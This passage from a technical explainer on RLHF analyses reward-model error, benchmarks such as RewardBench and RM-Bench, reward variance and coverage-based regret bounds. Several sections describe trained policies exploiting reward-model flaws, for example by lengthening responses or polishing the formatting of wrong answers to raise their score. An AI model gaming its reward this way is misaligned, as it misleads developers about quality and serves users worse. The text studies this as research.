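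A small effective number of responses is therefore weak evidence that the optimiser has few options. In the example with the ordinary and odd responses, the effective number was only 1.06, yet a tilt at β = 1 raised the probability of the odd response from 1% to 60%. A response with a probability of 1% adds little to the entropy, and one with a probability of one in a million adds even less, but an optimiser can make either likely if its learned reward is high enough.

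The narrowing also depends on the context. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. They also let a small aligned model supply single words wherever a large base model was unsure how to continue. Most of these words came early in the response, and they substantially lowered the large model's branching factor. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment training mostly steers a model towards patterns it already had. If so, the model probably keeps many of its other patterns but produces them less often.

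### One meaning, many wordings

Most of the 10^43 effective responses in the worked example could be different wordings of the same few points. In the medicine conversation, the advice not to take both products at once might contain ten places where any of three phrases would work. That advice alone would then have 3^10 = 59,049 versions.

The entropy splits exactly into a part for meaning and a part for wording. If M is the meaning of a response, and each response has one meaning, then

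H(response) = H(M) + H(response | M)

Two equally likely meanings contribute 0.7 nats of entropy. If the total is 100 nats, the remaining 99.3 come from the wording, so each meaning has an effective 10^43 wordings.

Training seems to narrow the range of meanings more than the range of wording. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages on 15 tasks, sampling 16 responses to each prompt. They converted the responses into vectors that roughly represent meaning and used the similarities between the vectors to calculate an effective number of distinct responses. This number fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models, but the variety of words and phrases stayed the same or increased. For stories by the version trained to reason before answering, the index of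 word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar loss for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Tuned models varied the location, genre and other features less than base models did, and larger tuned models mostly varied them less than smaller ones. But token entropy still carries some information about meaning, and Cheng and colleagues found that it predicts the variety of meanings better in tuned models than in base models.

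A type of response can be common in the training data even if each instance is worded differently. Suppose 30% of the recorded answers to the medicine question advise against taking both products. The reward model has been trained on many examples of this advice, but the next answer that gives it will almost certainly be a string that is not in the data. Learning is possible because a model that identifies the type can score the new string correctly.

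But a small change in wording can turn one type of response into another. An answer could repeat the familiar warning and then add that both are fine if the pain is bad. Most of the text would be the same, but the true reward would be very different. Measures of similarity can miss such changes. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on a set of conversations about contested values, the reasoning version's answers had become much closer to each other in their vector measure. A separate classifier still judged that the answers contradicted each other more than they agreed.

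### What size does to learning

NJFun needed only 84 estimates, but no table could hold 10^43 entries for a single history, let alone for all of them.

The second consequence is that no one can find the best response by scoring them all. At a billion scores per second, scoring 10^43 responses would take more than 10^16 times the age of the universe. Even with a perfect reward model, a system would still have to search for good responses, and in practice the search covers only those that some procedure generates.

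This is why language model training relies on policy gradient methods, which do not require a maximum over all responses. In the simplest form, the direction of each adjustment to the network is

gradient of J(π) = E[ r̂(x, y) × gradient of log π(y | x) ]

The average on the right is over the policy's own responses, so a sample is enough to estimate it. Because all responses share the same network, raising the probability of one also raises the probability of similar ones. Li and colleagues give another reason for preferring this approach to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. A policy gradient method can start from a language model that already writes plausible responses. Such a model is a poor starting point for Q-learning because its outputs are probabilities, which may differ from values by orders of magnitude.

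Finally, a model can score an untried response only by generalising from tried ones. In a table, an untried action has an empty cell, so a planner can treat it with caution. But a reward model assigns a number to every string, and the number alone doesn't show whether the data contained a thousand similar responses or none.

The reward that Li and colleagues wrote for their chatbot is an early example of this kind of generalisation. They wanted the chatbot to avoid messages that invite a dull reply, so they listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and penalised messages likely to receive one of them. They acknowledged that no list could cover every dull reply, but expected many of the others to have similar internal representations in the model, so avoiding the eight would mean avoiding those too. That is plausible for paraphrases of "I have no idea", but there is much less reason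 to expect a correct score for a response unlike anything in the data.

### How dialogue research has reduced the number of actions

The oldest solution is a fixed set of dialogue acts, such as asking for a place, confirming a time or reading out a result. Designers write the acts and their sentences, and the program learns only when to use each one. As with NJFun, the designers can check and test every action, but the system can do nothing they did not foresee. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) point out in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* that this works only in domains simple enough for a hand-written list to capture everything the system needs to do. An act for warning about a double dose of paracetamol is easy to write, but a general assistant would need acts for every other subject too.

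Zhao and colleagues have the program learn its own actions. One part of their network maps the dialogue history to a code, and another part turns the code into a sentence. In one version, the code has M symbols with K possible values each, giving K^M possible codes. Ten symbols with 20 values each would give about 10^13. They first train both parts on recorded dialogues, then use reinforcement learning to adjust only the choice of code.

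This design addressed two problems with reinforcement learning on individual words. Earlier systems drifted into incomprehensible language when trained to maximize reward, and a conversation could contain hundreds of word choices, any of which might have earned the reward. With codes, the system makes only one choice per turn. On MultiWoz, a collection of about 10,000 dialogues in six service domains, the method scored 18.2 percentage points above the previous best result.

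The drawback is that the sentence writer receives only the code, so any detail of the history that the code omits cannot affect the response. Reinforcement learning also cannot teach the system to express something that its sentence writer never learned. Designers cannot check the codes one by one, as they could with dialogue acts, because nobody assigns meanings to them.

A third approach is to choose from a short list of candidates. In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022), several programs propose sentences for a conversation about animals, such as a fact, a sound or a quiz question. A learned model scores the proposals and picks one, and the process repeats until the response is complete. Choosing three sentences in turn, each from ten candidates, allows 1,000 responses but requires only 30 scores. With so few options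 at each step, the system can use Q-learning, which Cohen and colleagues consider intractable for free text.

In a test with users of Google Assistant, the system had longer conversations, more cooperation from users and more explicit positive feedback than a version trained only to imitate good choices. Its weakness is that it can choose only among the sentences its programs propose, which may all be poor. Best-of-N works the same way, except that a language model proposes all the candidates. With N = 16, the reward model compares 16 responses out of an effective 10^43.

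The fourth approach keeps the full action space and generates the response token by token, starting from a model already trained to generate text. Li and colleagues first trained a network on about 80 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. They then had two copies exchange messages for up to five turns and used policy gradients to reward messages that were informative, coherent and easy to answer. The earlier training makes the search feasible because the policy starts with nearly all of its probability on plausible text.

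Reinforcement learning can make a dialogue system's language incomprehensible. To prevent this, some developers of word-level systems alternated between updates to increase reward and updates to imitate human dialogue. In RLHF, the Kullback–Leibler penalty has a similar function.

Today's chat assistants use this fourth approach, which lets them respond to almost any request. But the reward model then has to score whatever the policy writes, including kinds of response that no human judge has compared.

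## What the test error of a reward model measures

Developers test a reward model on held-out examples before they use it to train a policy. The result is an average over the data distribution D, the distribution of histories and responses in the training and test data. Researchers use three such averages, and a reward model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three measures

The error on a single response is e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y), the learned reward minus the true one.

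- The mean squared error is the average of e(x, y)² over histories and responses drawn from D.
- The comparison loss is the average of −log σ(r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b)) over held-out comparisons in which the judge chose a over b. It is the usual training loss, computed on fresh comparisons.
- The accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the judge chose.

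The four responses to the medicine question show how much these can differ. Their true rewards were −3.2 for the plain yes, 0.7 for the plain no, 0.8 for the conditional yes and 0.9 for the question about the label. This example assumes that all four are equally common in the data, that judges see each of the six pairs equally often, and that they choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

| Reward model | Mean squared error | Comparison loss | Accuracy | Pairs in the true order |
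|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.39 | 76% | 100% |
| Every score 10 too high | 100 | 0.39 | 76% | 100% |
| Every score a tenth of the true reward | 2.5 | 0.61 | 76% | 100% |
| Scores of the plain no and the label question swapped | 0.02 | 0.40 | 72% | 50% |

The last reward model puts half of the pairs in the wrong order, but its squared error is tiny because the three good responses have almost the same true reward. Even the exact reward model agrees with the judges only 76% of the time, since judges often pick the slightly worse of two similar responses. With real judges, the highest possible accuracy is unknown.

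Most theorems about reward models use the mean squared error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call it arguably the most common formulation, though it may not be the tightest. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, point out that developers typically cannot compute this error from preference labels, because it depends on the true reward. Developers can observe only the comparison loss and the accuracy.

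Under favourable conditions, the comparison loss limits the squared error. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean squared error in reward differences is at most about 13 times the excess loss, which is the comparison loss minus the loss of the exact reward model. (The proof combines Pinsker's inequality with the slope of the logistic function, which is at least 0.197 on this range.) An excess loss of 0.001 would keep the typical error in a difference below about 0.11. But developers see only the total loss, and the same total loss could come from an excellent reward model and inconsistent judges or from a poor reward model and consistent judges.

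The judges may also make systematic errors. If they like confident answers even when these are false, the reward model learns to overrate such answers, and this doesn't raise the test error because the same judges labelled the held-out comparisons. Developers can instead train a policy and ask people to rate its responses, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this check also relies on human approval, so it tends to fail where the training does. In experiments, researchers often avoid the problem by treating one large reward model as the true reward and training smaller ones to imitate it.

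### What comparisons leave undetermined

Given enough choices between a and b, one can estimate the probability that judges prefer a. Inverting the logistic function turns this probability into a difference of rewards:

log( P(a preferred to b | x) / P(b preferred to a | x) ) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

A reward model that predicts every preference probability exactly also correctly predicts the difference in reward between any two responses to the same history. Its error e(x, y) is therefore the same for every response y to a given history x, so e(x, y) = c(x). The comparisons do not determine c(x), which may be 10 for one history and −3 for another.

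In single-turn training this constant is harmless. It never changes which response scores highest, and it cancels out of the exponential tilt, as shown earlier. But it does inflate the mean squared error, as in the second row of the table. One can remove it by taking the variance of the error among responses to the same history and averaging over histories:

E_x[ Var( e(x, y) ) ], with y drawn from D given x

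This is 0 for the reward model whose scores are all 10 too high, and 2.4 for the one whose scores are a tenth of the true reward.

Each history has only one free constant if the comparisons connect all the responses. Suppose judges compared the plain yes with the plain no, and the conditional yes with the label question, but never compared responses across the two pairs. The data would then not determine how rewards in one pair compare with rewards in the other, and a reward model could score the plain yes above the label question without contradicting any comparison.

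Comparisons determine the scale of the rewards, because the size of the difference in reward between two responses sets how often judges prefer the better one. Accuracy does not depend on scale, so dividing every score by 10 leaves accuracy unchanged, but it weakens the exponential tilt exactly as much as making the Kullback–Leibler penalty ten times heavier would.

### What an average hides

The training error is the average over the comparisons used to fit the reward model, while the test error is the average over new comparisons from D. A large network can memorise its training comparisons, including the judges' mistakes, so its training error may be low while its test error is high. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, which helps prevent this, but eight of the eighteen top reward models that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained for *RewardBench 2* (2025) were trained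 for two passes.

Developers can estimate test accuracy well. With 10,000 independent comparisons and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is below one percentage point. Comparisons that share a prompt carry less information. Lambert describes how InstructGPT's judges ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives up to 36 comparisons. Shuffling these into the training data as separate examples led to overfitting because they were so strongly correlated.

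But even an exact value for the test error leaves open where the errors are. All four of these reward models have a mean squared error of 0.01:

| Responses with an error | Size of each error |
|---|---|
| All | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 100 |

If the true and learned rewards both lie between 0 and 1, as Tang and colleagues assume, no error can exceed 1. That excludes the last two rows but not the second. In general, the probability under D of an error of size t or more is at most the mean squared error divided by t², so when the mean squared error is small, large errors must be rare in the data. We cannot tell from this bound which responses have large errors, or how often a policy will produce those responses after training on the learned reward.

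Accuracy is even less sensitive to rare failures. If a type of response has probability 1 in 100,000, at most about 1 in 50,000 comparisons includes it. A reward model that gets all of those comparisons wrong loses at most 0.002 percentage points of accuracy.

### What a clean test can rule out

A real test has a limited number of examples. If the reward model fails on a share p of the data distribution, the chance that n independent examples contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when

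p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If no failure appears in n examples, the failure rate may therefore still be about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 10,000 examples, this is 0.03%.

A type of response with probability 1 in 100,000 is absent from a test of 10,000 examples about 90% of the time, since (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90. Developers would need about 300,000 examples for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Most rare types can be missing from the test even when they are common as a group. For example, if 1,000 such types together make up 1% of the data, the test would contain about 100 examples of them, but more than 900 of the types would not appear.

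Developers can get around this limit by writing test cases for a particular type of response, such as advice that leads to a double dose, but only if somebody has thought of that type.

### What current benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of prompts and responses. The benchmark's makers choose this set, so it can differ both from a developer's own data and from what the trained policy will write. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

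RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The six domains are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), and questions with several equally good answers. The best reward model in the original evaluation, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% for staying on topic but only 66.3% for precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that the same model scored 80.0% on another benchmark, JudgeBench.

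RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a reward model. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer is longer or more attractively formatted than the right one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists these scores:

| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (version 0.2) | 67.6 | 42.1 | 71.9 | 88.9 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 56.1 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
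| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| The same model with 40 million training pairs | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 |

The first reward model averaged 67.6% overall but did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, so a policy could raise its reward by improving the formatting of wrong answers. The newest models have largely fixed this particular weakness, which the benchmark's makers had known to test for.

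### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

A benchmark score is useful to developers if it predicts how well a policy trained with the reward model will perform. The evidence that it does was already weak in 2024. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with results after RLHF. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also warned that a higher benchmark score does not necessarily lead to a better policy.

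How well a reward model's test accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting responses depends on how developers use the model. For best-of-N, accuracy predicts quality well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. Reward models with very low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies because they were built on a different base model from the policy or had learned from a different mix of prompts.

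*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested more combinations, training four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One reason is that accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. Policy gradient methods shift probability towards responses that score above the policy's current average, and they do so faster for responses that are already common. A common but mediocre response can therefore absorb most of the probability and stall training, so a reward model can help by mistakenly underrating it. When Shang and colleagues stopped counting errors on responses that score below the policy's average, the correlation usually improved, though it remained below 0.4.

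They also prove, for a simplified policy, that reward errors on responses the initial policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training. The theorem covers a fixed training time, and the probability below which a response must fall shrinks exponentially as that time grows, so the result does not rule out harm from rare failures in longer training.

Other studies point to errors that a policy learns to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained on a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise its score by writing longer responses. Response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The paper concludes that such weaknesses mattered more than RewardBench scores. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts. On one benchmark, their accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and the correlation between accuracy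 and policy quality was 0.37. The correlation was 0.95 for a score that also checked the explanations, which suggests that some of the correct verdicts came from faulty reasoning that failed on the policy's own responses.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once, in creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories at every size tested, but the judges that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. With 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, and the other peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method. The ratings came from a larger model that matched readers' votes 79% of the time, and a follow-up with a different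 evaluator was inconclusive, so the result may not hold for human readers. Training the judges improved both their accuracy and the peak quality of the policies, so accuracy was still relevant.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges, and the more accurate one trained the better policy. Both judges checked answers to science questions against lists of criteria. One, with 1.7 billion parameters, applied a small classifier to the model's internal representation, while the other, with 8 billion, wrote out its verdicts. On a fixed test set, the smaller judge scored 0.84 for agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts and the larger one 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training raised the policy's own score from 0.23 to 0.64 with the smaller judge and to 0.59 with the larger.

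### Reward variance

A policy can learn slowly even from a reward model that ranks responses perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with the reward variance, which is the variance of r̂(x, y) over the policy's responses to a history. Subtracting the average reward from every score doesn't change the policy gradient, so the gradient depends only on how scores deviate from the average. If the policy's responses all get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if their order is correct. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this minimum time ten times longer.

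They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the true reward. They varied how many of the training comparisons came from the policy's own responses, with the rest from an existing dataset. They also built a reward with perfect accuracy and low variance by compressing the differences in the true reward. They put all rewards on a common scale.

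| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's responses | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Learned half from each | 64% | 76% | 0.56 |
| Learned only from the dataset | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| True reward, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation comes from only a few rewards, one of them designed to be accurate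 but have low variance, so it does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

Variance affects how fast the policy changes, whether or not it improves. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. When they trained for longer on learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. For safety, high variance with a few badly overrated responses is worse than low variance, which mostly wastes computing time.

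### Testing on the policy's own responses

The table also shows that a reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on which responses it is tested on. The model trained only on the dataset was 76% accurate on the dataset's responses and 59% accurate on the policy's. A more direct test would therefore measure the error on responses that the policy generates during training. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues call for a related check: training a new policy on the finished reward. In their simulated control tasks, learned rewards sometimes failed when reused this way.

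*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured the error throughout training. The researchers calibrated a judge on answers from four other language models, froze it, and used it to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Over the 25,600 responses in each run, the judge's probabilities continued to track how often the policy was right, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This result is reassuring, but the policy was small, and the true reward of every response came from an answer key, which most conversations don't have.

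## When a low test error does limit the loss

A low test error limits the harm from a faulty reward model if the trained policy's responses are similar enough to those in the data. For a single turn, a short calculation shows how similar they must be.

### Splitting the regret

Let π* be the policy with the highest average true reward J, and π̂ the policy with the highest average learned reward Ĵ. Adding and subtracting the learned rewards of both policies splits the regret of π̂ into three parts:

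J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the reward model underrates the responses of π*, and the last is the amount by which it overrates those of π̂. The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned reward than π̂. Dropping it and writing e for r̂ − r gives

regret(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]

where E_π is the average over histories and over the responses that π writes to them.

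In the medicine example, one reward model swapped the scores of the plain no (true reward 0.7) and the label question (0.9). A policy that maximises this learned reward always answers with a plain no, so its regret is 0.2. The learned reward is 0.2 too high for the plain no and 0.2 too low for the label question, so the bound is 0.4. The middle bracket accounts for the 0.2 difference between the bound and the regret.

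Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each history, but that constant cancels here too. So we can replace the mean squared error in the bounds below with the variance of the error among responses to the same history.

The argument requires only that π̂ has at least as high a learned reward as π*, the best policy. It therefore also works if we replace π* with any other policy whose learned reward is no higher than π̂'s, such as the reference policy.

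### From the data to the policy's responses

The test error concerns responses drawn from the data distribution D, while the two terms of the bound concern responses drawn from π̂ and π*. To connect them, let w(x, y) = π(y | x) / D(y | x), which is how many times as likely a response is under the policy as in the data. Assume for now that users send the same mix of histories as in the data. Then, for each history,

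E_π[e] = Σ_y π(y | x) e(x, y) = Σ_y D(y | x) w(x, y) e(x, y) = E_D[w e]

The average error on the policy's responses is thus a weighted average over the data, with more weight on responses that the policy favours. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such an average:

E_D[w e] ≤ √(E_D[w²]) × √(E_D[e²])

To see why, let a and b be the two square roots. Expanding the square shows that the average of (w/a − e/b)² is 2 − 2E_D[w e]/(ab). This average cannot be negative, so E_D[w e] is at most ab. The same argument with −e in place of e covers responses that the reward model underrates.

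E_D[e²] is the mean squared error. The other average is the coverage coefficient, C(π):

E_D[w²] = Σ_y D(y | x) × (π(y | x) / D(y | x))² = Σ_y π(y | x) × π(y | x) / D(y | x) = E_π[w]

It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of their probability under the policy divided by their probability in the data. Averaging over histories as well and writing MSE for the mean squared error, the result is

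regret(π̂) ≤ √(C(π̂) × MSE) + √(C(π*) × MSE)

The coefficient is 1 if the policy produces each response as often as it appears in the data, and larger otherwise. If a policy keeps only the responses that make up a share p of the data, without changing their relative frequencies, its coefficient is 1/p. A coefficient of 100 is like restricting the policy to 1% of the data.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, the typical error on the data is 0.01. A coefficient of 100 multiplies this by 10, so the error term is at most 0.1. A coefficient of 10,000 multiplies it by 100, which gives a bound of 1. This bound is uninformative because no error on this scale can exceed 1. Developers would have to reduce the mean squared error to 0.000001 to bring the bound back to 0.1.

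The same formula limits how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below the reference policy's. Suppose the data consist of the reference policy's responses, so that policy's coefficient is 1. If the trained policy's coefficient is 100, its true reward is at most 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 below the reference policy's.

The bound is often loose. In the medicine example with swapped scores, all four responses are equally common in the data, so a policy that always gives the same one has a coefficient of 4. The mean squared error is 0.02, so each term is at most √0.08 ≈ 0.28 and the bound on the regret is 0.57, while the actual regret is 0.2. The inequality is exact only if the errors are proportional to w, meaning that the reward model most overrates the responses whose probability the policy has raised most. Optimisation tends to move the policy towards this case because it favours responses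 with high learned rewards, some of which are high by mistake.

Under the previous section's favourable conditions, an excess comparison loss of 0.001 keeps the mean squared error in reward differences below 0.013. The variance of the error among responses to the same history is half of this, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.08. If both coefficients are 4, the regret is at most 4 × 0.08 = 0.32, but if both are 38 or more, the bound is too large to limit the regret.

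### Long responses

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the ratio w is too. If training raises the probability of a token from 0.40 to 0.42, the token becomes 1.05 times as likely. If training does this to every token in a 200-token response, the response becomes 1.05^200 ≈ 17,300 times as likely. A policy whose responses are all like this has a coverage coefficient of about 17,300, which makes the bound vacuous at a mean squared error of 0.0001. The table gives the coefficient for other lengths and ratios.

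| Ratio for each token | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 54 |
| 1.02 | 7.2 | 52 | 2,800 |
| 1.05 | 130 | 17,300 | 300 million |
| 1.10 | 13,800 | 190 million | 4 × 10^16 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a quick way to check whether the bound is useful. It is the average of log w over the policy's responses, and the average of w is at least the exponential of the average of log w, so the coverage coefficient is at least exp(KL(π ‖ D)). With a mean squared error of 0.0001, the bound is vacuous once the divergence from the data reaches log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, or 0.046 nats per token in a 200-token response.

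The coefficient is finite if the data come from a language model and responses have a maximum length, because a language model gives every response some probability. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a related constant, which depends only on the base model and is finite for the same reason. But a finite coefficient can still be too large for the bound to be useful. In the earlier example with an effective 10^43 responses to one history, a policy that always writes one typical response has a coefficient of around 10^43. The mean squared error would have to be below 10^−43 for the bound to limit the loss.

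One can bound the coefficient in advance for the two simplest ways of using a reward model. Suppose the data consist of the reference policy's responses and the learned reward lies between 0 and 1. One of the two ways, the exponential tilt, multiplies a response's probability by exp(βr̂)/Z(x). This factor is at most e^β, because the reward is at most 1 and Z(x) is at least 1. The error term for the tilted policy is therefore at most e^(β/2) times the typical error, or 0.027 for β = 2 and a typical error of 0.01. The tilt maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so its regret against π* can also include up to KL(π* ‖ π_ref)/β of reward lost to the penalty.

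Best-of-N can return a response only if it appears among the N draws, which has a probability of at most N times the response's reference probability. The coefficient for best-of-N is therefore at most N, as Huang and colleagues also show. With a typical error of 0.01, the reward model overrates the chosen response on average by at most 0.04 for 16 draws and at most 1 for 10,000 draws.

### Average and uniform coverage

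The coverage coefficient averages the ratio w over the policy's responses. A stricter measure takes the largest ratio of all:

C_∞(π) = the maximum of π(y | x) / D(y | x) over all responses y

The average coefficient is never larger than the maximum, and it can be much smaller. Suppose a policy copies the data distribution 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time writes one particular response, which has a probability of one in a billion in the data. This response is about 10 million times as likely under the policy as in the data, so uniform coverage is about 10 million, while the average coefficient is about 100,000. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 0.15, so a small divergence does not guarantee a small coefficient.

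In this example even the average coefficient is too pessimistic. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, the bound is √(100,000 × 0.0001) ≈ 3.2, which is empty. But the unusual response accounts for only 1% of what the policy writes, so it adds at most 0.01 to the average error when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The other responses add at most another 0.01. More generally, for any cap M of at least 1,

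|E_π[e]| ≤ √(M × MSE) + the share of the policy's responses whose ratio exceeds M

The first term comes from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to the responses below the cap, and the second from assuming the largest possible error on the rest. So a low test error still limits the loss if the policy rarely produces poorly covered responses.

Huang and colleagues use a similar cap to analyse best-of-N. Drawing more responses makes it more likely that a good one is among the candidates, but it also raises the error term √(N × MSE). If the comparison policy has good uniform coverage, a well-chosen N keeps the regret close to √(C_∞(π*) × MSE), up to constants and a logarithm. If only its average coverage is good, the regret can be of order MSE^(1/3) whatever N is. For a typical error of 0.01 (an MSE of 0.0001), and ignoring the other factors, the regret is 0.01 in the first case and about 0.046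 in the second.

### Prompt shift and policy shift

So far, the histories have had the same distribution in the data as in use. Tang and colleagues drop this assumption. They compare the joint distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data with the joint distribution that the policy produces in use, and prove that

|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ (their coefficient) × √MSE

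Both averages are over the trained policy's responses. The paper's coefficient is the square root of the one in this section, so 100 here corresponds to 10 there. The Kullback–Leibler penalty doesn't affect this bound because it is the same under either reward and cancels in the difference. The inequality covers a single policy, so bounding the regret requires it for both π̂ and π*.

They also show that the coefficient is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy. With both factors squared to match the notation here, suppose 10% of the prompts in the training data are medical, but 40% of those that users send are. Medical prompts are then 4 times as likely as in the data and other prompts two-thirds as likely, so the prompt factor is

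0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × (2/3)² = 2

If the policy factor is 100, the joint coefficient is at most 200, and the error term rises from 0.1 to at most 0.14. In this example the policy shift matters far more than the prompt shift. Separating the two shifts is useful because they have different causes. Developers can correct a prompt shift by collecting prompts from the right users, but this does not help if the policy writes new kinds of response.

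The drawback of the split is that the worst prompt determines the policy factor. If the coefficient is 1 for 99.9% of prompts and 10,000 for the rest, the policy factor is 10,000, even though the joint coefficient without prompt shift is only 11.

The full theorem of Tang and colleagues includes both a reward-shift error and a sampling error. The sampling error shrinks as developers evaluate the policy on more prompts and responses, but the reward-shift error does not. Developers therefore cannot learn how far the learned reward is from the true one by measuring the learned reward more precisely.

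Including the policy's own responses in the data would lower the coefficient. If a share c of the responses in the data come from the policy, no response can be more than 1/c times as likely under the policy as in the data. With a share of 10%, the coefficient is at most 10 and the error term at most 0.03 in the running example. This guarantee applies only to the policy that supplied the data, so the coefficient may be large again once developers train a new policy on the updated reward model.

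### No method avoids the dependence on coverage

A cleverer method might seem able to use the same reward model without needing good coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do so in the worst case. Fix a history, a reference policy that supplies the data, and any number C* between 16 and the largest possible coefficient. For every method of choosing responses, there are a true reward, a reward model with the permitted mean squared error and a comparison policy with a coefficient of at most C* such that

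regret ≥ ¼ √(C* × MSE)

With C* = 100 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, this is 0.025.

The proof starts with a reward model that gives every response a score of 0. The method produces some policy π̂ from this model, which contains no information about which responses are good. The proof then sets the true reward to be as unfavourable to π̂ as the error budget allows. It raises the reward for responses that the comparison policy produces more often than π̂ and lowers it for those that π̂ produces more often, with larger changes for responses that are rare in the data.

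If π̂ has a coefficient above C*/8, it has moved far from the data. The comparison is then the reference policy, and the true reward is low for the responses that π̂ made more common. If π̂ has a coefficient of C*/8 or less, the comparison is a policy further from the data, and the true reward is high for the responses to which π̂ gave too little probability. So whether a method is cautious or bold, some true reward consistent with the test error gives it a regret of at least a quarter of √(C* × MSE).

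This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that reward models usually make such damaging errors. The proof also does not restrict the true reward to a fixed range, so for very large coefficients the lower bound can exceed the width of a 0–1 scale.

The lower bound depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy, while the upper bound for straightforward optimisation also depends on the coverage of π̂. Pessimistic methods, described in the discussion of remedies, can remove the dependence on π̂'s coverage.

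### Concentrability

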